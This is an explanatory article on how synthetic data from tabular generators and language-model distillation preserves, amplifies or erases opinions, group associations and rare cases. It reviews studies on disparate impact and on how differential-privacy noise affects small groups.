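# Do models trained on synthetic data inherit or distort the values in the source data?

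## What does it mean for synthetic data to carry values?

Synthetic data is data that a model produces rather than data that people collect from the world. For example, a statistical agency may publish a file of invented households whose ages and incomes follow the same patterns as those of real households. An AI company may have one language model write millions of worked answers and then train another model on them. In both cases, people use the synthetic data in place of the original, and the two may differ. Pensioners may appear less often in the invented households than in the real ones. An opinion that seven in ten people held may appear in nine in ten of the new model's answers.

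### From source data to downstream model

Source data is the original material, which usually comes from people. A model called the generator learns from it and produces synthetic data. Someone then trains another model, called the downstream model, on the synthetic data.

Survey and census records are the older example. *Developing synthetic microdata through machine learning for firm-level business surveys* (2025) describes the basic procedure as fitting a generative model to a dataset and then sampling another dataset from that model. Suppose a table has one row per person and columns for age, sex, education and income. The generators tested in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) first choose which columns to treat as directly related, such as education and income, and then count combinations in the real table, such as how many graduates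 fall into each income band. Together, the counts define a probability for every possible row, and the generator draws new rows at random with those probabilities. A university lab can then use the synthetic rows to train a model that predicts income, without ever holding the real ones. The US Census Bureau released a file of roughly this kind in 2013, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, which joins answers from a large income survey to tax and benefit records.

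Sampling from a fitted model does not by itself protect the people in the data. *tidysynthesis* (2026) warns that a generator can overfit, following the confidential records so closely that it risks disclosing them. Many agencies and researchers therefore add differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can change the output. NIST, the US standards institute, explained in 2025 guidance that random noise hides the individual while leaving the database useful for overall statistics. In the income table, the generator would add noise to its counts before drawing any rows. A smaller privacy budget, a number written ε, means more privacy and more noise. The Census Bureau adopted the method for the 2020 census after attacks on its 2010 figures showed that outsiders could reconstruct people's answers. According to *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026),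 the Bureau now produces its protected statistics in the format of synthetic records. These serve well-defined purposes, such as population counts for drawing electoral districts, but it is harder to serve research whose questions can't be specified in advance.

When the model being trained is a language model, the generator is usually one too. The generator is called the teacher, the downstream model is the student, and training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs is called distillation. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes two ways to do this. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next word. A developer who can see only the teacher's text, as is usual with commercial models, trains the student to predict the words the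 teacher wrote. The difference matters for values because a written answer shows only the word the teacher chose at each point, not the alternatives. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 30%, full access passes on both probabilities at once, but a student trained on text needs many answers to learn them.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an example. The developers collected about 250 million mathematics problems and had two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write out reasoning and an answer for each. They joined each problem, its reasoning and its answer into one document, and discarded solutions that had not finished within 15,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That left about 1.2 trillion tokens of training text. They did not check the solutions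 against reference answers, and argue that a solution that ends in a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps.

One pass through the chain is a round. A developer can then use the student as the teacher of another model, which is why van Duijn and colleagues draw the process as a loop. Repeated rounds raise a separate concern, model collapse, in which models that keep training on model output lose rare cases, diversity or accuracy. A shift of two percentage points may be harmless in one round, but it could grow, stay the same or fade in later rounds, and a single-round experiment cannot show which.

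### Why developers use it, and how much

Agencies produce synthetic data mostly so that researchers can study records that the law or a promise of confidentiality keeps closed. Language model developers use it partly because the supply of human-written text is limited. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce a 2024 projection with a median estimate that training runs will use up the public stock of such text in 2028. Generated text is also cheaper than commissioned human writing, and developers can control its difficulty, style and coverage. The *K2-Horizon* developers wanted material that is scarce on the web, especially explicit reasoning.

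Some developers now use trillions of synthetic tokens in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. About 10 trillion of the tokens in the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data are synthetic, and four of the six models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another open model, for which over 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated as part of a 20 trillion token mix. Most of them are web pages rephrased by a model. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an entirely synthetic pretraining corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. These figures come from developers who publish their recipes. *K2-Horizon* notes that even open releases rarely disclose how their data was produced, so any estimate of the industry-wide share would be guesswork.

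### What counts as a value

In ordinary speech, a person's values are the things they care about and would make sacrifices for. Researchers who study synthetic data use the word more narrowly, to mean patterns they can count in data or in a model's behaviour. Three kinds of pattern matter here.

Opinions and preferences are the most obvious values that synthetic data can carry. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained models on known mixtures of the two groups' answers and counted how often each model gave each group's majority answer. Their agreement score is the number of matches with one group divided by the total number of matches with either group. A model that gives the Democratic answer to 120 questions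 and the Republican answer to 60 would score 120/180, or 0.67, for agreement with Democrats. A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often.

Associations between groups and outcomes are less visible because they don't appear in any single record. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) discusses Amazon's abandoned program for ranking job applicants. The program had learned from past résumés, most of them from men, and marked down résumés that mentioned women's teams or clubs. No record stated that men make better employees, but a generator that copied the records faithfully would copy that association too.

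The third kind is the presence of rare cases. Every dataset has a tail of them, such as a small religious minority, an uncommon illness, or an opinion that one person in two hundred holds. Calling the tail a value stretches the word, but losing it has similar consequences, because a downstream model cannot learn from cases missing from its training data.

Researchers count frequencies partly because there is little else to observe. Because a model's values are hard to observe directly, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) records the probability that the model gives to each point on an answer scale, over 242 questionnaire items, and converts the results into scores on ten dimensions from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) examines conduct instead, by having twenty models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. Counting frequencies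 is also practical because source data already consists of them, so a researcher can measure the same quantity in the source data and in the trained model.

When applied to models, the word "values" loses much of its ordinary meaning, including the idea that people have reasons for their values and make sacrifices for them. Economists test whether people mean what they say about their values by comparing it with what they pay. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) points out that such tests have no direct analogue for a model, which has nothing at stake. The values a model professes also don't reliably match its choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares what models endorse in the abstract with what they pick in concrete scenarios, and finds that the size of the mismatch depends heavily on whether the questioner allows a neutral answer.

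Even the thin notion can be hard to measure. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the noise from prompt wording and random seeds was larger than the differences between models on six of ten survey items. Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) adds that a model can agree closely with people on average and still combine its answers differently. For example, it might match the public's views on taxes and on immigration separately, but not the correlation between them. Liu and colleagues use a group's majority answer as the group's opinion, which they acknowledge hides the views of members who disagree.

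### Four outcomes

Suppose 700 of 1,000 people in a survey want their town to build more housing and 300 do not. A generator trained on the survey produces synthetic answers, a downstream model trains on those answers, and a researcher asks that model the same question 1,000 times.

| Answers in favour | Answers against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (70%) | 300 (30%) | inherited |
| 770 (77%) | 230 (23%) | amplified |
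| 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | weakened |
| 1,000 (100%) | 0 | minority pattern erased |

With seven points of amplification, the minority loses nearly a quarter of its share. Liu and colleagues measure amplification the same way, subtracting a majority position's share of the training data from the model's agreement score, which here would give 0.07 out of a possible 0.30. Erasure is the maximum amplification, at which the minority position disappears. It deserves a separate name because the next model, if it learns only from these answers, has no trace of the minority to recover.

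None of the four words implies that the outcome is good or bad. A census office wants inheritance, but Amazon should have worried about it. Andrey and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their work with earlier research on fair synthetic data. That research assumes the real data is biased and deliberately has the generator learn a different distribution. Andrey and colleagues treat the real data as sound and ask whether the copy is equally good for every group.

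### Where change can enter

Distortion can arise at any point between the survey and the final answer:

- A generator has a limited form, and one that records only links between pairs of columns cannot reproduce a pattern that depends on three columns at once.
- When a group has few records, chance has more influence on the generator's estimates for that group.
- Privacy noise that hardly alters a count of 5,000 can swamp a count of three.
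- The way an operator samples outputs matters, because a generator that has learned a 70/30 split exactly will still give the majority answer every time if the operator always takes the most probable one.
- Selection of outputs can remove a kind of case along with the bad examples, and the *K2-Horizon* cut-off for unfinished solutions presumably cost more hard problems than easy ones.
- The downstream training method has an effect of its own, for Liu and colleagues found that different training recipes exaggerated the same mixtures of opinion to different degrees.

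### Survival and addition

Synthetic data may preserve the values in its source data, and the model that generates it may also add values of its own. Writers often conflate these two effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), for example, uses "bias inheritance" to mean that a model trained on a language model's text spreads or amplifies that language model's biases. Those biases are the generator's, and may never have been in the data the developer set out to extend.

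A firm might show a language model twenty personnel records and ask for ten thousand more. If most of the engineers in the output are men, the cause may be the twenty records or a pattern the model learned in training. The output alone doesn't show which, so *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) separates the two by experiment. It uses the records the model would generate from its own prior expectations as a baseline, then changes the bias in the example records by controlled amounts and measures how far the output moves from that baseline.

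A generator's additions need not be harmful. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) studied a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the original data, the second sentence tended to follow from the first when the two shared many words, and this misleading cue was stronger in the synthetic data. The paper also predicts that a generator's broad knowledge will correct some biases, in certain cases better than human writers would, but it does not establish which effect is larger. A generator can also add opinions when the task contains none. Liu and colleagues found that student models picked up their teachers' political leanings from answers to school mathematics problems.

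Cofone and colleagues classify synthetic data by how much of it comes from collected records and how much from its makers' assumptions about the world. Some synthetic data only transforms collected records, some augments them with the help of assumptions, and some is simulation based on hardly any records. The more a dataset depends on assumptions, the more it matters whether generation added values that the source data lacked. A tabular generator trained only on a census file is at the opposite end of this range. It has no earlier training from which to import a view of engineers or Republicans, so any differences between its output and the file come from the copying process.

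## Does one round of synthetic data represent every group equally well?

A generator fitted only to a census file often makes more mistakes on some groups than on others, even though it learns from nothing else. Researchers first suspected the noise added to protect privacy. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021), by Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, showed that some private generators narrow the gap in size between majority and minority groups while others widen it. Andrey and colleagues also ran generators without this noise, and the synthetic data was still much worse for some groups than for others.

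### What each group loses

Andrey and colleagues say a generator has no disparate impact if replacing real training data with its synthetic data reduces model quality by about the same amount for every group. To measure the reduction for black women, for example, someone could train one model on real data and another on synthetic data to predict income, then test both on real black women who were not in the training data. The reduction is the difference in quality between the two models.

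In symbols, the loss of group k is

Lₖ = u(f(D), D′ₖ) − u(f(D̃), D′ₖ)

Here D is the real data, D̃ is the synthetic copy, and D′ₖ is a set of real test records from group k. The function f stands for whatever the user does with a dataset, such as training a classifier, and u scores the result. The definition requires |Lₖ − Lₛ| ≤ τ for every pair of groups k and s, where τ is a tolerance the user picks. If f does nothing, u can measure how far a group's synthetic records are from its real ones.

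Two groups can lose the same amount of accuracy and still have unequal results. If a model trained on real data is right for 90% of one group and 80% of another, and synthetic data lowers those figures to 88% and 78%, both groups lose two points. The generator therefore passes, but the ten-point gap remains. If the second group had fallen to 70% instead, it would have lost ten points, eight more than the first group, and the generator would fail under any tolerance below eight points.

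This definition does not require correcting bias in the source, so a perfect copy of a prejudiced dataset meets it. Some methods do correct the source, for instance by weakening a link between gender and income. The definition is therefore a sensible standard for a statistical agency but a poor one for a company that distrusts its own hiring records.

### Why one group gets a worse copy

The generators that Andrey and colleagues tested differ in how many links between columns they can record and how complicated those links can be. Both factors limit the patterns each generator can reproduce.

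Approximation error arises when the generator can't represent a group's true pattern. For example, a generator might let income depend only on a person's group and one other column. In group A, 60% of graduates have a high income wherever they live. In group B, 60% of graduates in the capital do, but only 20% of graduates elsewhere, and half of B's graduates live in the capital. If the generator links income to education, it reproduces the pattern for A's graduates exactly, but it gives every graduate in B a 40% chance of a high income, which is too low in the capital and too high elsewhere. Collecting more records would not fix this, because the generator still could not link income to both education and location.

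Estimation error comes from having too few records. If 20% of a group has some characteristic, an estimate from 10,000 records will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 records by about 4. A group whose members vary more also needs more records for the same precision.

A small group can also lose out in a less obvious way, because these generators choose which links between variables to keep by scoring candidates on the whole file. If group B is a tenth of the file, keeping B's link between region and income improves the fit for only a tenth of the records, and the generator may drop it in favour of a link that helps the majority a little. In that case, the generator could have represented B correctly but selected a structure that suits A.

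### Experiments on invented populations

These causes are mixed together in a real survey, so Andrey and colleagues built artificial populations whose true patterns they knew. Each population had six yes/no columns, one of which showed whether a record belonged to group 0 or group 1. They drew ten sets of random probabilities, altered each set to create four settings, and sampled 40,000 records from each resulting population.

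In the base setting, the two groups were equal in size. In the fewer-samples setting, group 1 had 10% of the records. In the higher-complexity setting, the groups were again equal in size, but one column in group 1 depended on three others, while no column in group 0 depended on more than two. In the double-disadvantage setting, group 1 was both small and complex.

They scored each copy by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic probabilities. This equals the share of records that would have to change category for the two datasets to match. They subtracted group 0's distance from group 1's, so a positive number meant a worse copy for group 1.

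With a 10% minority, the difference was positive for every generator, meaning that the minority was copied less well than the majority. This was true even of PrivBayes, which ran at ε = 100 and added so little noise that Andrey and colleagues count it among the non-private methods. It gave the minority a slightly worse copy every time, but its copies were nearly perfect and the two groups never differed by more than 0.01.

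Complexity mattered most for generators too simple to capture it. MST links the columns in a tree, with no loops, and cannot represent any of these populations exactly. It rarely favoured either group in the base setting but nearly always favoured the simpler group in the higher-complexity setting. GreedyBayes, which lets each column depend on a fixed maximum number of others, showed the same pattern when that maximum was two.

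Generators that already did poorly on the complex group produced a larger gap when that group was also small. AIM, which builds its model from small tables of up to three columns, showed no disparate impact from complexity alone when run without noise. But when the complex group was also small, the gap was larger than the one that small size produced by itself. Andrey and colleagues suggest that AIM had selected a structure that was adequate for the majority but too simple for the minority. They tested this by fitting a separate generator to each group, so that the majority's records no longer affected the minority's structure. This removed the extra gap, leaving roughly the gap seen in the fewer-samples setting.

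With privacy noise, a group's complexity could again affect how well it was copied. At ε = 1, AIM copied the complex group less well even when the groups were equal in size, possibly because noise disturbed its choice of links. PrivBayes did not have this problem. Noise made no visible difference to MST, whose simplicity was already causing larger errors.

### The American Community Survey

For a real case, Andrey and colleagues used nearly 490,000 records of black and white people in the five most populous states from the American Community Survey, a large household survey run by the US Census Bureau. They divided the records into four groups by gender and race. There were similar numbers of men and women, but about ten times as many white people as black people. They trained the generators on 80% of the records and used them to produce 500,000 synthetic ones. They repeated this on ten random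 splits and averaged the results.

They then compared real and synthetic two-way tables, which count the records with each combination of values in two columns, such as education and income. The errors below are average total variation distances multiplied by 100, for generators without privacy noise. An error of 12 means that, on average, 12% of a group's synthetic records would have to move to another cell to match the real table.

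| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 7.55 | 6.94 | 16.04 | 16.39 |
| GreedyBayes, up to 2 links per column | 5.69 | 5.14 | 15.58 | 13.81 |
| GreedyBayes, up to 4 links per column | 3.25 | 3.42 | 10.06 | 10.03 |
| AIM | 3.17 | 3.48 | 12.03 | 11.21 |

Every generator reproduced data about black people less accurately than data about white people. Andrey and colleagues conclude that more expressive generators tend to have both smaller errors and smaller disparities, and the two versions of GreedyBayes fit that pattern. AIM fits the claim about disparities less well. Its error for black men is 8.86 points above its error for white men, slightly more than the difference for MST, a much cruder generator. AIM compares even less favorably in relative terms, with nearly four times as much error for black men as for white men.

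Andrey and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict income level and tested them on real people. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high earner above a randomly chosen low earner. On this measure the differences were much smaller. Training on noise-free AIM data instead of real data lowered the score by 0.74 points for white men (from 88.2% to 87.4%), 1.08 for white women, 1.34 for black men (from 87.2% to 85.9%) and 1.48 for black women.

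The order of the groups can also change. With MST, white women lost the most, at 10.36 points. Black men lost 8.02 points, only slightly more than the 7.94 white men lost, even though the tables for black men were more than twice as inaccurate.

The measures disagree partly because the table error averages over every pair of columns, including those that have nothing to do with income. If a column does little to predict income, the generator can get it badly wrong for black men with almost no effect on the AUROC. The classifier also learns from all four groups at once, so well-copied white records probably help it rank black men correctly where education predicts income in much the same way for everyone. Neither effect would help a sociologist who used the synthetic file to describe black households. Andrey and colleagues warn that a badly modelled column may look unrealistic or even prejudiced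 to human readers.

### A separate generator for each group

The obvious remedy is to give each group its own generator, so that the majority can't determine the structure of the minority's synthetic data. Andrey and colleagues counted the members of each group, fitted the separate generators, and drew synthetic people from them in matching proportions. The drawback is that each generator has fewer records to learn from, even for patterns that all the groups share.

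With noise-free AIM, using separate generators cut the error in the tables from 12.03 to 2.98 for black men and from 11.21 to 3.16 for black women. It also halved the error for white men, to 1.55. The separate generators used the same records, so a shortage of data cannot explain most of the original error.

The error for black men in one-column tables averaged 6.84 when all groups shared an AIM generator and 0.49 when black men had their own. The training data included well over ten thousand black men, enough to estimate the shares in one column, so the most likely explanation is that the shared generator failed to capture how some columns differed by race. A generator that misses a difference between groups gives every group something close to the majority's pattern, so almost all of the error falls on the minority. Suppose 50% of white men and 30% of black men own their homes, there are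 ten white men for every black man, and the generator records no link, direct or indirect, between race and ownership. It will give both groups an ownership rate of about 48%, which is off by two points for white men and 18 for black men.

Separate generators helped the classifiers much less, and sometimes harmed them. With noise-free AIM, the AUROC loss for black women fell from 1.48 points to 0.82, but the loss for black men rose slightly, from 1.34 to 1.41. With MST, separate generators cut the table error for black men from 16.04 to 6.91 but doubled their AUROC loss, from 8.02 points to 16.17. With GreedyBayes limited to three links per column, white men's loss halved, while black men's grew from 6.14 to 8.26. Andrey and colleagues hypothesize that separate generators may miss some information that a shared one captures and that matters for predicting income. This is plausible, but they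 did not test which links were missing.

The benefit also depends on the privacy budget. The next table gives AIM's error in two-way tables at each budget, for men only.

| Privacy budget | White men, shared generator | Black men, shared generator | White men, separate generators | Black men, separate generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 2.86 | 8.60 | 2.57 | 8.12 |
| ε = 10 | 1.95 | 8.22 | 1.41 | 4.44 |
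| ε = 100 | 2.70 | 11.04 | 1.41 | 2.92 |
| no noise | 3.17 | 12.03 | 1.55 | 2.98 |

At ε = 1, using a separate generator for each group barely helped black men. In three-column tables, it raised their error from 16.72 to 17.86. Their AUROC loss also rose, from 2.04 points to 2.55, and black women's rose from 1.91 to 2.71. The same amount of noise distorts a small group's counts more, and separate generators must re-estimate shared patterns from each group's own noisy counts.

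Andrey and colleagues conclude that separate generators are unsuited to strong privacy, but their classifier results support this better than their tables do. With PrivBayes at ε = 1, separate generators cut the error for black men in two-way tables from 16.12 to 10.78 but increased the AUROC loss for black men from 2.50 points to 3.84. An agency that publishes tables could therefore reasonably choose separate generators even if a lab that trains classifiers reasonably avoids them.

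The shared AIM generator was more accurate with noise than without it, but this doesn't mean that noise helps. Andrey and colleagues had to write their own noise-free version of AIM, which uses different rules to select tables and decide when to stop. Comparing groups within the same row of results is safer, and black men have a much larger error in every row for the shared generator.

### Synthetic patients

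Hospitals increasingly generate synthetic data with neural networks, which have no explicit list of links for a researcher to inspect. Andrey and colleagues expect the same kinds of error to occur in these networks but to be harder to trace. *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) compared four neural generators with BayesBoost, which is based on networks of links, using health datasets of 10,000 and 1,879 people. The neural generators often made downstream classifiers less fair to underrepresented groups, and BayesBoost did best. The difference may not be due only to the type of generator, because BayesBoost deliberately generates extra cases of the kinds that are hard for a model to predict.

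Synthetic data can underrepresent majority groups as well as minorities. In *MedEqualizer*, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three neural generators on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients in Boston, and compared each demographic subgroup's share of the real and synthetic records. One of the generators, CTGAN, produced 21 subgroups at less than 80% of their real share and 32 at more than 125%. It generated too few white survivors, especially older women, and far too many black men who died. CTGAN evens out common and rare categories during training, which may explain the overrepresentation. Chance alone could push the smallest subgroups past these thresholds, but it would not explain the shortage of white survivors, who are among the largest groups. A model trained on these synthetic records could easily overestimate how often black men die in intensive care.

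A good overall score can hide errors within groups. In *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026) tested calibration in a simulated population of 50,000 adults at risk of heart disease. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 5% of the people it gives a 5% risk go on to have heart trouble. They measured how far the slope of the calibration curve was from its ideal value of 1. For the whole population, a model trained on data from the best of their four generators was off by 0.048, slightly better than the 0.065 of a model trained on the original data. But when they split the population into five bands by neighbourhood disadvantage, the model trained on synthetic data was off by 0.15 to 0.35 in every band, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the model trained on the original data. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. The largest error was in the least disadvantaged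 band, so checking only the groups that usually fare worst would have missed it.

In *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation*, Josling, Diouf and Khanna (2026) offer the best evidence on how the size of the source data matters. They generated synthetic patient histories, without adding privacy noise, from an Alzheimer's study with 2,409 participants, MIMIC-III with 46,520 patients, and hospitals in Queensland, Australia, with 3.5 million patients. For each source, they trained one classifier on real records and another on synthetic ones, then tested both on real patients. The classifiers predicted a diagnosis at the next visit for the Alzheimer's study, death in hospital for MIMIC-III, and a return to the emergency department within 30 days for Queensland.

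They reported the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in how often a classifier recognises true cases. A gap of 0.17 between men and women would mean that the classifier finds, say, 80% of true cases in one sex and 63% in the other.

| Source and grouping | Gap after training on real data | Gap after training on synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's study, age | 0.24 | 0.35 |
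| Alzheimer's study, gender | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| MIMIC-III, age | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| MIMIC-III, gender | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| MIMIC-III, ethnicity | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Queensland, age | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Queensland, gender | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Queensland, neighbourhood disadvantage | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The gaps grew most in the smallest dataset and hardly at all in the largest, as we would expect if estimation error caused the growth. But the three sources also differ in their patients, prediction tasks and some details of the generator, so dataset size may not be the only cause. The Alzheimer's figures are also uncertain because Josling and colleagues held out only a tenth of the data for testing, and the gender gap there probably depends on a few dozen diagnoses.

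Even with 3.5 million patients, the synthetic copy of the Queensland records was incomplete. The real records contained 11,784 different diagnosis codes and the synthetic ones 10,095, so about one in seven disappeared in a single round. The gaps between large groups, however, stayed almost the same.

Results look better when synthetic data supplements real data. Training on both lowered the ethnicity gap in MIMIC-III to 0.46, slightly below the 0.49 from real data alone, but in the Alzheimer's study the gaps stayed well above those from real data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports a more consistent gain from pretraining a classifier on synthetic chest X-rays. On one collection of real X-rays, the classifier improved on the baseline for all eight groups defined by sex and race or ethnicity. On a second collection, it improved for seven,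 with no significant change for Asian women.

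## What does differential privacy do to small groups and rare cases?

Differential privacy adds as much noise to a count of 20 people as to a count of 10,000, so the smaller group's figures become proportionally much less accurate. The guarantee also prevents any generator, however good, from reliably reproducing a case that appears in only one record.

### The guarantee and its noise

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as fitting a generator to a dataset and drawing synthetic rows. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

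Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr is the probability over M's random choices. S can be any property of the output, such as "the synthetic file contains a widower aged 97". The privacy budget ε limits how far the two probabilities can differ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1 and 22,000 when ε is 10. The term δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, often around 0.00001. Since D and D′ can swap places, the limit applies both to adding a person and to removing one.

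Adding Laplace noise to a count meets this definition with δ = 0. One person changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, or a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, whatever the size of the group.

| People in the group | Typical noise at ε = 0.1 | Typical noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 14% | 1.4% |
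| 20 | 71% | 7.1% |

At ε = 0.1, a group of 20 has about a 7% chance of getting a noisy count of zero or less. This much noise can occur even when the total budget seems large, because the budgets of successive measurements add up. A generator that splits a total budget of 1 evenly across ten tables has only 0.1 for each. Every cell in a table can use the full 0.1, since each person falls into only one cell.

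### Why a generator cannot reliably copy a unique case

Suppose one patient in a hospital's records has a rare illness, and the hospital uses a synthetic data generator with ε = 1 and δ = 0. If the generator would never produce the illness without her record, it can't produce the illness with her record either, because e^ε times zero is zero. If it would produce the illness in one synthetic file in a million without her record, adding her record can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million.

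Letting the generator invent rare illnesses more freely would not help. The limit also applies to the probability that a file leaves the illness out, so a generator that includes the illness in 90% of files made with her record must include it in at least 73% of files made without that record. Someone who found the illness in a synthetic file would then learn very little about whether any patient had it. The guarantee is meant to hide this, so no improvement in the generator can remove the conflict.

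The limit weakens as more patients have the same illness. Each record removed can change the probability of the generator producing the illness by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k records can change it by up to e^(kε). If ε = 0.1 and the generator would produce the illness in one file in a million without these patients' records, ten patients can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million, and a hundred can raise it to at most 2.2%. With about 138 patients, the factor reaches a million and the limit no longer matters. At ε = 1, 14 patients are enough. In general, the limit stops mattering once k is larger than about ln(1/p)/ε, where p is the probability of the illness appearing without those k records.

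Beyond that point the definition permits a faithful copy, but a particular generator may still fail to reproduce the case. The conflict can also disappear if the generator has learned about the case from other data. A language model trained on public web text about the illness can write about it under any privacy budget, but how often it does so will then depend more on the web text than on the hospital's records.

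### Private generators and the size of groups

Researchers found that differential privacy harmed some groups more than others in classifiers before they looked for this effect in synthetic data. In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov showed that training with DP-SGD, a differentially private method, reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups, including groups for which the models were already less accurate. DP-SGD limits how much each example can adjust the model and adds noise to the combined adjustment. A model tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar examples, which lead to larger adjustments, so the limit probably removes more of what it could learn from rare groups.

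In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro tested whether private synthetic data has the same problem. They used records of about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census, nearly 50,000 Texas hospital stays, the purchases of 152,369 shoppers, and the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. For each setting, they trained ten generators and drew ten synthetic datasets from each. On the census and hospital data, the privacy budgets ranged from 0.01 to 100.

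PrivBayes made the groups more equal in size. It adds Laplace noise to tables of counts, replaces negative results with zero, and then converts the counts into probabilities. Replacing the negative results raises small counts on average. At ε = 0.1, an empty cell gains an average of five fictitious people and a cell of two averages about six, while a cell of 1,000 still averages 1,000. Consistent with this, the groups became more equal as ε shrank, and the effect was stronger when their original sizes were more unequal.

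PATE-GAN had the opposite effect. Like other generative adversarial networks, it trains a generator to produce records that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. For privacy, it divides the real records among several discriminators, which vote on whether a record looks real. It then adds noise to the votes and uses the results to train one more discriminator, and the generator learns only from that one. With ten voting discriminators, a group of 100 records would supply about ten examples to each. Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro suggest that the voting discriminators learn to recognise the largest classes best, which pulls the generator towards those classes. In the Texas data, when one sex made up less than a quarter of the records, PATE-GAN generated almost no records of that sex except at the smallest privacy budget.

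Noise does not fully explain PATE-GAN's behaviour. When the digit 8 was a tenth as common as the most common digit, PATE-GAN produced no 8s even with the noise switched off. The software may also matter. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, tested six public implementations and found that none reproduced the performance first reported for the method, and that all six leaked more private information than they should have.

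Classifiers trained on the synthetic data generally lost more accuracy on minorities, or lost it less predictably, whether the generator had made those groups larger or smaller. The extra minority records from PrivBayes probably don't help because they come from noise and contain no information about real members of the group. Unlike the earlier work on private classifiers, *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* reports that almost every group lost accuracy, so the majority did not gain at the minority's expense.

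The unequal harm appeared at larger privacy budgets (ε) when the group was smaller. When men and women were equally common in the census data, classifiers trained privately on the real records lost more accuracy on women than on men only at ε = 0.1 or below. When women made up 5% of the records, this happened at ε = 10, and when they made up 1%, it happened even at ε = 100. Classifiers trained on PrivBayes data behaved most like these privately trained classifiers.

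Privacy noise can also create an association that the source data lacks. In one experiment, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro balanced the real records so that sex was unrelated to income or length of hospital stay. At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN's synthetic records still contained a link between sex and the outcome. A model trained on those records could learn this spurious link.

### Two remedies and their costs

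Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, tested four private generators on two income datasets and on COMPAS, a set of US criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending. They trained classifiers on the synthetic data, then compared men with women, or two racial groups, on how often each classifier correctly identified positive cases and how often it raised false alarms. With three of the generators, the differences between groups were larger on average than after training on real data, and on one income dataset they nearly doubled.

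The same three generators often reduced the share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as women with high incomes. Classifiers trained on synthetic datasets in which this share fell tended to be less fair. The fourth generator, MST, preserved the shares almost exactly and did not make the classifiers less fair. MST did much worse in the experiments by Andrey and colleagues, so its success here may not extend to other tasks. Results varied less between privacy budgets of 1 and 8 than between repeated runs at the same budget.

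Bullwinkel and colleagues then balanced the real data before fitting the generators. They divided it into four cells by group and outcome, then randomly discarded records from the larger cells until all four were the size of the smallest. If the smallest cell held 1,000 women with high incomes, for example, they would keep 1,000 people from each cell. This made the classifiers fairer with almost no loss of accuracy.

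However, the synthetic data then no longer describes the population. In this example, half of the women and half of the men would have high incomes. That may be acceptable for a company training a classifier, but a statistical agency could not publish the file as a description of the country. Discarding records can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Removing one person from the smallest cell means discarding one more person from each of the other three, so four records change instead of one. In the worst case, a generator run at ε = 1 then gives people in the smallest cell only the protection of ε = 4.

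In *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024) propose fitting a separate private generator to each group, as Andrey and colleagues later did. Each person belongs to only one group, so every generator can use the full privacy budget.

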